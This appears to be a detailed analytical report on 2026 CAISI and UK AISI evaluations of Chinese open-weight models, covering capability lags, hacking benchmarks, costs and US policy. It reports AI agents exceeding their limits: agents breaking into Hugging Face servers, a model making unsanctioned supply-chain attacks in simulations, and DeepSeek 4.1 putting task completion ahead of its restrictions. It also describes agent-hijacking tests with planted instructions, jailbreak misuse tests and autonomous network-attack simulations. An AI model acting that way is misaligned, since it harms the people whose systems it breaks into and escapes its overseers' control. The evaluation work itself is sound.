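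The cyber result is also the least certain. CAISI tested V4 on only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used its statistical model to estimate the rest. It used other AI models' results to determine how hard each challenge is, estimated V4's ability from the challenges V4 attempted, and predicted how many of the others V4 would solve. This assumes that the challenges that are hard for other models are also hard for V4. If V4 were unusually good at some type of challenge missing from the sample, 32% would be too low. CAISI gives neither the number of challenges V4 attempted nor a margin of error for this score, and the July report repeats the estimate without a margin of error.

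Even if V4 had matched Opus 4.6's cyber score of 46%, the weighted gap to GPT-5.5 would have shrunk only from 20 points to about 17. The PortBench result is firmer, because in July CAISI scored V4 at 43.8 ± 5.4 and GPT-5.5 at 78.0 ± 2.6, a difference much too large to be due to chance.

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but the three competitions were too easy to show which model is better. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on them, and even GPT-5.4 mini scored 90% or more on each. V4 may be as good as GPT-5.5 at mathematics, or a harder test might separate them. GPQA-Diamond has partly the same problem. Scores on FrontierScience were further from the maximum, and there V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by about five points, with a margin of error of about three points on each score.

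### Other estimates

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared CAISI's chart with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a private company that ranks models. CAISI's chart seemed to show American models pulling away, while the gap on the Intelligence Index had stayed roughly constant. The Decoder added that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda", but its only evidence was the difference between the charts, which different tests would be enough to produce. In its written findings, CAISI doesn't claim that the gap is growing, only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months.

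In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) converted the Artificial Analysis scores into months of lag. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored 51 and matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The two measures define lag in nearly the same way, so the difference of almost three months seems to come from the choice and weighting of benchmarks.

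Epoch AI has published several figures that are easy to confuse, but its comparison of countries measures the same gap as CAISI's eight-month estimate. It found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* said V4 was consistent with an American lead of about that size, and that the lead might be growing.

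Epoch AI's comparison of open with closed models gives a smaller gap. Epoch estimated it at three months in October 2025, and on 29 May 2026, four weeks after CAISI's evaluation, it reported an average gap of four months since January. Most of the leading open models were Chinese by then, so comparing open with closed models explains little of the difference from CAISI's estimate. The period covered explains more of the difference from Epoch's own seven-month figure, which is an average going back to 2023 and includes years when Chinese developers were much further behind. But for spring 2026 alone, Epoch's four months and CAISI's eight conflict.

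One explanation is the mix of private and public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post by a team that runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, used 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each one, the team recorded when the first closed model and the first open model reached a series of evenly spaced scores, usually 5% apart. DeepSeek's R1, for example, reached several of these scores in January 2025, 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The results were nearly the same when the team counted only Chinese open models.

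| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Chinese and American models, public and private tests | about 8 |
| DeepSeek, April 2026, as Willison quotes it | V4 Pro and the frontier | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, average since January | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
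| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the first closed model to match it | 3.4 |

CAISI's figure is at the high end of the table, but within the range one would expect from an evaluation that gives held-out tests heavy weight. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones.

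In late 2026 the best American model on the Artificial Analysis index scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap had been nine points in June, but the two figures are hard to compare because Artificial Analysis changed its method in between, which lowered the Chinese scores somewhat. The article also forecasts that the gap could reach nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train on their models' outputs. The measured estimates it cites are lower. In September, Mozilla put open models three to six months behind.

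### Private tests and public ones

Hartford's objection to the first DeepSeek report, that nobody outside the government can check a private benchmark, applies more strongly to the evaluation of V4. Half of the weighted gap in May came from two tests that outsiders can't run, while the main finding in September held up on public tests.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes a more technical version of the objection, calling for evaluators to publish how each model did on each task, not just the totals. With such data, researchers can check whether a task separates stronger models from weaker ones, and whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or partly something else, such as skill with a particular answer format. CAISI's V4 evaluation gives only totals, so a reader can't tell whether V4 lost on PortBench because it generally writes worse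 programs or because, say, it failed completely on a few types of program.

The usual reply is that public tests have a worse fault, because their questions leak into training data and some developers may deliberately train on them. The gap is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, as one would expect if developers of open models trained on test questions more than their closed rivals did. The WeirdML team suspects that developers of open models fail to filter out benchmark data, train towards the test, or both.

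CAISI's own scores support the leakage explanation less than they first appear to. V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and 44% on the held-out PortBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 78%. V4's drop could mean that it had practised on the public test, but GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell about as far, from 73% to 41%. PortBench may be harder and better at separating strong models from middling ones. V4's poor score on the cyber benchmark, which CAISI describes as public, also weakens the case for leakage. Leakage probably explains some of the gap, but these scores can't show how much.

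Private tests can also favour the closed models. CAISI ran V4 on its own servers, so DeepSeek never saw the questions, but questions for American models go through a cloud service. The WeirdML team notes a similar problem with ARC-AGI-2 and with FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems to which OpenAI has had access, and concludes that the gap on its own private test may be overstated for this reason. Nothing suggests that an American company trained on CAISI's tasks, but the tests were more strictly held out from DeepSeek than from its rivals.

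The ARC Prize Foundation's published results provide a partial outside check on CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores. A commenter on the WeirdML team's post compared the two. Opus 4.6 scored about 69% officially against 63% from CAISI, and GPT-5.5 scored 85% against 79%. CAISI discloses that it averages the scores differently, which lowered both American models' results by about six points. The comparison gives some reassurance that CAISI ran the American models competently and didn't inflate their scores. The commenter had no official score for V4 to compare.

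CAISI could also publish the grid of which model passed which task, since it already needs that grid to calculate the capability score. With the tasks identified only by number, the grid would reveal nothing a developer could train on. Other people could then recalculate the score with different weights, leave out the estimated cyber result, or check whether V4's failures cluster.

### Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini

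This time the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. To choose a reference model, CAISI removed the American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Its capability score of 749 is close to V4's 800, and their margins of error overlap, so the two are fairly matched on performance.

The price filter is harder to defend. CAISI's first report had shown that token price is a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task. A model with expensive tokens may need few of them, but the filter would have excluded it before CAISI measured its cost per task. The method suits a buyer who considers only models with cheap tokens, but it doesn't show whether an American model with higher token prices would have done the same work for less.

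V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Two benchmarks were left out of the comparison: PortBench, because CAISI's cost method couldn't yet handle partial credit, and ARC-AGI-2, because of the faulty GPT-5.4 mini run. CAISI did not publish an overall average like September's 35%.

For each benchmark, CAISI averaged the cost over the tasks that both models solved, so that a model wouldn't look cheap because it solved only the easy ones. This leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which customers also have to pay. The two models solved similar shares of most benchmarks, so the omission probably matters little here, unless one tends to run much longer on tasks it fails.

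The prices CAISI used help to explain why the result varied so much between tests.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has already read (cached) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new text, a fifth as much for text it rereads, and about a quarter less for text it writes. If an agent read ten million tokens during a task, 300,000 of them new, and wrote 200,000, V4 would cost $1.36 and GPT-5.4 mini $1.85. If a million of the ten million tokens were new, V4 would cost $2.57 and GPT-5.4 mini $2.33. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the kind of work, even when both use the same number of tokens. In real runs, the number of tokens also differs between models.

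These are the developers' own prices. As with V3.1, another company hosting V4 could charge more or less, and might not offer the steep discount on cached text that makes V4 cheap for agents that reread the same material many times.

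## July 2026: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and joint testing with the United Kingdom

Three government assessments of Chinese models came out within about a week in July 2026. CAISI published its report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July. Around the same time, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. CAISI and UK AISI then published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 23 July. Both agencies found GLM-5.2 roughly as good at hacking as a model Anthropic had released four months earlier. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the newest American models, which the agencies did not name and tested with their filters off.

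### GLM-5.2 gained mostly in hacking

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July but did not release it until 17 July, which probably explains why the text includes a market value from after 8 July.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capability score was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Its separate score for hacking came close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The table gives the percentages behind those scores, except for three mathematics competitions on which all five models scored 95% or more.

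| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 | none | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rebuilding a program) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
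| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench was new to CAISI's list. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns up to 16 flags per task for reaching stages that range from crashing the program to making it run any code the attacker chooses. CAISI reports the share of all flags each model captured.

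On software and science, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are within about two points of each other, which is less than the margin of error, and V4 is slightly ahead on PortBench. The case for GLM-5.2 as the best open model therefore depends on hacking, where V4 has only an estimated score on one benchmark and none on the other, so CAISI's description of it as "probably" the best is about right.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, whose tasks no developer has seen. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. Z.ai's claim also fails on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, where GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points. CAISI did agree that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, if "coding" includes hacking.

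CAISI changed its tests after finding an eight-month lag for V4 in May, so the six-month lag may not reflect an improvement. The 15 benchmarks it names for the July score do not include ARC-AGI-2, the puzzles that produced about a third of V4's gap to GPT-5.5. Dropping them would make almost any Chinese model look closer to the frontier. If the four remaining domains count equally, hacking and software together account for about 90% of the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

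### Hijacking and misuse

For agent hijacking, CAISI replaced the AgentDojo tests of September 2025 with its own private benchmark, HijackEval. The model works as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. Evaluators hid malicious instructions in each of these three places and tried to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, they tried 31 publicly available attack texts on practice scenarios, then used the most effective one on new scenarios, much as a real attacker would.

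None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used its automated search for new attacks, which took more attempts to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American closed-weight ones.

The automated search is better evidence of what a determined attacker could do, but it covered only one malicious task and one hiding place. Still, GLM-5.2's results make it hard to treat the weaknesses CAISI found in DeepSeek's models as typical of Chinese developers.

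The misuse tests had mixed results. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and sent them to each model with and without a jailbreak. It used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak. The jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, perhaps because a prompt convoluted enough to get past a refusal also makes the request less clear.

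GLM-5.2 was far more willing to help when requests didn't state a motive. CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, allowed up to 300 messages on each, and counted how many messages passed before the model or a filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused. It will probably refuse to write malware to rob a named company, but it will fully try to write a working exploit for a flawed program. A model that refused would be useless to security researchers, who ask for such exploits every day, but GLM-5.2 also can't stop a criminal who doesn't mention the crime.

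On biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than the other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI's test records whether a model answers and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct. A model may answer readily but incorrectly. On DualChem, the later chemistry benchmark by Scale AI and CAISI, models were right only about half the time, and they usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, according to FedScoop. GLM-5.2's willingness to answer is a weakness in its safeguards, but CAISI didn't test how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

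### Filters off for one test and on for the other

CAISI ran the American models in two different configurations.

| Tests | American models | Chinese models | What the set-up measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | System-level safeguards off, trained refusals still active | Downloaded weights, trained refusals still active | What the model itself can do |
| Hijacking and misuse | System-level safeguards on, as the public gets them | Downloaded weights with no filter added | What a user meets by default |

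Turning the filters off for the capability tests makes sense, because a filter that stopped GPT-5.5 halfway through an exploit would make the model look weaker than it is. It also gives the closest comparison with GLM-5.2's weights, which come without filters.

The drawback is that the American models' hacking scores are for versions that the public can't use. GPT-5.5 captured 40.7% of the flags on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. If the filters on the public version of GPT-5.5 stopped half of its attempts at the start, its score would fall to about 20%, slightly below GLM-5.2's. Outsiders can't tell what the public version would actually score. CAISI measured how far the filtered models got on ten of these tasks before they were blocked, and it could have scored those runs as well.

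Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, ran into this problem when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July. Its investigators needed to analyze the attackers' code, but safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it. The investigators used less capable open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

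Turning the filters on for the misuse tests is just as defensible, since each model then behaves as it does for its users. But as with the jailbreak results of September 2025, the scores can't separate the effect of training from that of filters. This time, CAISI could have measured the effect of training alone by sending the 30 malicious requests to the filter-free versions of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 that it already had.

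The two sets of results can mislead when read together. The version of GPT-5.5 that captured 40.7% of the flags is a different product from the one in the misuse tests, and no customer can buy a version with both sets of results. Mythos Preview, the strongest American model on four of the six benchmarks above, has no results in the misuse tests. The choice of American models for the capability tests raises the American scores, and the choice for the misuse tests lowers the number of harmful American answers. Neither choice is wrong for its own purpose, but GLM-5.2 appears in both sets of tests as the same bare model.

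CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place in all its tests. This had little effect on the hacking benchmark results, because the model never refused an exploit task. It matters more for the misuse results, which apply only to people who use the model unmodified.

### The British estimate of the gap

UK AISI also studied these models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it compared open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and looked only at hacking. It published the analysis within days of Kimi K3's release on 16 July.

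It used two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks in areas such as finding security flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. Eighteen were within reach of someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

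| Open-weight model | Closed models it matched on the short tasks | Result on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, four months older | Got as far as Opus 4.5, just under seven months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, five months older | Fell short of Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

UK AISI concluded from these results that recent open-weight models trail the leading models by four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 on both tests, but it fits V4 only on the short tasks. On the simulated network, V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model at hacking even when it was new, so V4's lag there must be longer than seven months. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It adds that a model may stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track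 of a long task, and that the results can't show which.

The result from the short tasks is more reliable, and it matches CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Opus 4.6. Because the two agencies used different tasks, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

The figure also held when UK AISI raised the token budget. It had limited each attempt at the short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, but in separate work it has found that raising such limits changes how capable models look and how fast the frontier seems to move. It therefore repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens each, and every open model still matched the same closed ones. UK AISI did not tune its set-up to the open models, which it says probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are.

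There is less evidence that the gap is closing. UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but it did so in internal tests of models it doesn't name, and that range overlaps with the new one. A narrowing is plausible, but the public evidence for it consists of two models released within two months of each other. Clark (2026) still reported the shrinking gap in *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, under the line "The cyber-eschaton cometh".

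Press coverage presented the finding about open models as a comparison between countries. Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish article drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Chinese developers had been six to ten months behind their American competitors in 2025 and had narrowed the gap to about four months in some cases. This mistake makes little difference to the new figure, because both open models in the July analysis were Chinese. It may matter for the 2025 figure, because the unnamed open models behind it could include American ones.

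UK AISI also compared costs at the developers' advertised prices. A full attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 cost $0.28. An attacker could attempt the network about 70 times with V4 for the price of one attempt with Opus. Repetition helps when a model sometimes succeeds, but it helps little when the model gets stuck at the same step every time. UK AISI got past V4's occasional refusals by trying a few more times.

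For UK AISI, the lag matters because it gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities in a model without filters. How much time they have now depends on how soon open-weight models match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would reach the level of the April models between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns against this kind of projection, since GLM-5.2 caught up with models from before the April jumps.

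### Kimi K3: a test without the weights

Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, when the public could use the model but not yet download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says the agencies ran only a selection of hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", but does not describe the setup.

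CAISI had tested GLM-5.2 independently of its developer, but the evaluators could not do the same with K3 because its weights were not yet public. They must have used either a hosted service or a copy that Moonshot supplied. If they used a service, its operator could in principle have seen the test questions or changed the model, and the evaluators would have had trouble ruling that out. The results are also harder to link to the weights that people later downloaded. UK AISI had said in its gap analysis that it would test K3 once the weights were public, so the joint test came earlier than planned.

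| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags captured on ExploitBench | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two, in earlier tests |

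The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the exact figures as 32.2%, 24.4% and 76.2%.

Full code execution, the worst outcome that ExploitBench records, means that the attacker can make the target run any program. K3 captured nearly a third of the flags but never achieved this, so it made V8 misbehave but never took control of it. Failing all 41 tasks doesn't prove that K3 can't take control, because a model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 41.

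The single complete attack attracted attention because it came from a model that anyone would soon be able to download. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They also listed what the simulation lacks, including defenders, security software and any penalty for setting off an alarm. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the run showed that K3 could finish the path under test conditions but left open how reliably it could attack real networks. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The 32 steps also take different amounts of work, so step 17 is not necessarily halfway through the attack.

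K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies do not report testing K3 on openly malicious requests, the kind GLM-5.2 mostly refused.

The comparison is least transparent about the American models, which UK AISI and CAISI describe only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and report as averages. Their average on ExploitBench was 76.2%, much higher than the best score in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 six days earlier, which was Mythos Preview's 57.2%. GLM-5.2's own score rose only from 21.4% to 24.4% between the two publications, so the difference probably comes from newer American models rather than a change in the set-up. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which UK AISI was testing later that month, are obvious candidates. Without names, readers can't work out how many months K3 is behind or whether the American models are on general sale. As in the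 GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off.

The agencies also placed K3 on a chart of hacking ability over time, using the statistical method behind CAISI's capability score. The other models' positions are based on many tasks in several areas of hacking, but K3's is based on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error, as the agencies point out. That margin doesn't account for the possibility that K3's skill at attacking a browser is unrepresentative of its hacking ability overall. The chart would place K3 too low if it is better at breaking into websites than into V8, or too high if it is worse. The chart also doesn't include K3's result on the simulated network, where it got more than half as far as the American models.

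Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reached similar conclusions on the main points. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's suites, usually stopping after the early stages. On FrontierCyber, the company's harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified solution, much as it failed to reach full code execution on ExploitBench. Irregular has worked with UK AISI on research into testing budgets, but their tests are different.

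K3 seems to have been much closer to the frontier in general ability, which none of these results measure. In July it ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot claims that K3 beats both models at rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reports. CAISI's private benchmark PortBench tests something very similar, and Z.ai's coding claims had not held up on it a few weeks earlier. CAISI published no PortBench result for K3.

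### What the second government changed

The clearest British contribution was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a whole network. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models had relied on separately scored challenges, and none had included such a simulation. The joint test also adopted UK AISI's rule of ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. ExploitBench and the chart followed CAISI's report on GLM-5.2.

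The joint test covered fewer subjects than any of CAISI's own. It left out mathematics, science, software engineering, hijacking, biology, prices, downloads and Chinese politics. British involvement does not explain most of these omissions. CAISI, working alone, had left censorship out of its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in May, and its GLM-5.2 assessment does not cover political narratives, cost or adoption. The agencies attribute their short list of tests to K3's hosting, but they must also have been limited by time, since they published a week after the model's release.

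CAISI's tone had also softened before the United Kingdom joined the testing. In September 2025, NIST had announced the DeepSeek results under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks", with a warning about national security. CAISI called GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security "mixed" and credited it with resisting hijacking. The joint text on K3 is similarly dry, and repeats almost word for word the GLM-5.2 finding that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

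British influence shows more in the caveats. The warning that the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for raising alarms closely follows UK AISI's own analysis. The comparison by country comes from CAISI. The joint assessment compares K3 with "U.S. models" and charts American models against those of the PRC, whereas UK AISI's gap analysis sorted models into open and closed and never mentioned China. Sorting by openness is more useful to a company deciding how quickly to repair its systems, because an open-weight American model with K3's abilities would be just as hard to withdraw.

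The joint assessment does not estimate K3's lag in months, although both agencies had published such an estimate for GLM-5.2. K3's score comes from one benchmark and the American models are unnamed, so a figure in months would have suggested more precision than the test could support.

### After July

UK AISI and CAISI updated the K3 page on 12 August without explaining the change. Neither appears to have tested the released weights since. As of 25 November, UK AISI's blog listed no further tests of K3 or of any other open-weight model's hacking skills, although the institute had planned in July to continue testing. CAISI does not appear to have published another evaluation of a Chinese model.

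Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, calling it the most powerful model in its series, and Z.ai followed GLM-5.2 in August with GLM-5.3, which had better coding and agent skills. By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models. The July figures therefore predate newer releases from both Chinese and US developers. No government has published a measurement showing whether an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level by November.

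UK AISI seems to have shifted its attention towards American models and its own procedures. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned software supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it described changes to the security of its evaluations, after the July incident with its own test agents. The incident may have slowed other cyber work, though this is a guess.

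A later British study, published on 26 October, tested whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous data before training. This matters for open-weight models generally because the protection doesn't depend on a safeguard that users can remove. UK AISI found the method effective and selective, but further training may undo its effect.

CAISI could now use DualChem, released in October, to check a Chinese model's chemistry answers for accuracy. Its biology test for GLM-5.2 did not check answers for accuracy.

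The published assessment of DeepSeek's newest model, version 4.1, comes from Fangcun AI, a private Chinese company. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the company found that the model was substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and close to leading closed models in several areas, but that it sometimes put finishing a task ahead of the restrictions on it. Global Times is state-run and its article gives no scores, so the praise is weak evidence until someone repeats the tests, which any government could do with the model's weights.

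## August to December 2026: what governments did with the results

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but a bad test result can still influence what companies install, what hosting firms offer, what government agencies buy and what lawmakers propose. Between August and November 2026, the White House left open-weight models out of its new testing framework and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies. The chairmen of two House committees then proposed extending the ban to all Chinese models. CAISI's results seem to have played only a small part in these decisions, which depended mainly on whether a model is open and where its developer is based.

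### A framework for closed American models

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary programme of government tests before release. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework for these tests was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the start date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day, officials told AI companies at a closed meeting that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

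The exemption also applies to open models from American companies such as Nvidia. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported the general exemption for open models.

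The Straits Times and the Journal relied on unnamed sources, and the White House had no immediate comment, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. When the Protect Democracy Project sued for records, the government withheld all the records it found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

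Officials did not publicly explain why they left out open models, but there are several plausible reasons. The programme depends on developers handing over models before launch, and CAISI has no such agreement with any Chinese company. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others in the industry had objected to curbs on open models. Trump was also due to meet Xi Jinping in less than two months, though none of the reports says the summit influenced the decision.

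The exemption changes little for Chinese models, because CAISI can test their weights without permission once they are public. It matters more for American open models, because their developers can't fix copies that people already have. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open models, but the framework's request for it covers only closed models.

The gap may be small for now, since few American open models are likely to reach the framework's threshold for hacking ability. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, says the government might review exempt models later if their abilities jump.

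Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, so the exemption was a setback for him. His company sells closed models and would benefit from a rule that also bound its open rivals, but the argument about recall holds whoever makes it. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead criticised the secrecy, saying that showing the framework only to a few companies raised doubts about how the government judges the safety of advanced models, according to UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*.

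### DeepSeek and federal purchasing

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. He signed the order on 24 July, but the public learned of it only in October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. (CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives the date as 26 June.)

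DHS objected that DeepSeek collects personal information and stores data in China, where the state has wide powers to obtain it. It also cited research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) lists some of the sources in the order's footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and an analysis of the app by the security company NowSecure. The Czech and South Korean agencies relied on the same kinds of evidence in 2025. CAISI's work may appear elsewhere in the footnotes, but its tests don't measure most of these risks.

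The ban covers more than this evidence supports. It extends to outside products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which would seem to include an American company's tool that runs the weights on an American server and sends nothing to China. The Czech agency had exempted such local copies. Two of the reported grounds could apply to them. DHS wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and it warned of inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. CAISI's measurements of hijacking, jailbreaks and political slant in DeepSeek's models would have supported the wider ban better than a warning about what the models "may" contain, though CAISI had not tested them for malware or backdoors.

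Contractors must find out whether they or their subcontractors have used DeepSeek's products in government work, and they have three business days to report any they identify, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days of the order's issue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order appeared in the Federal Register. A contractor that first heard of the ban in October may have been too late to ask its agency to seek an exception, though Bot Mutiny notes that the notice doesn't specify how to count the 60 days.

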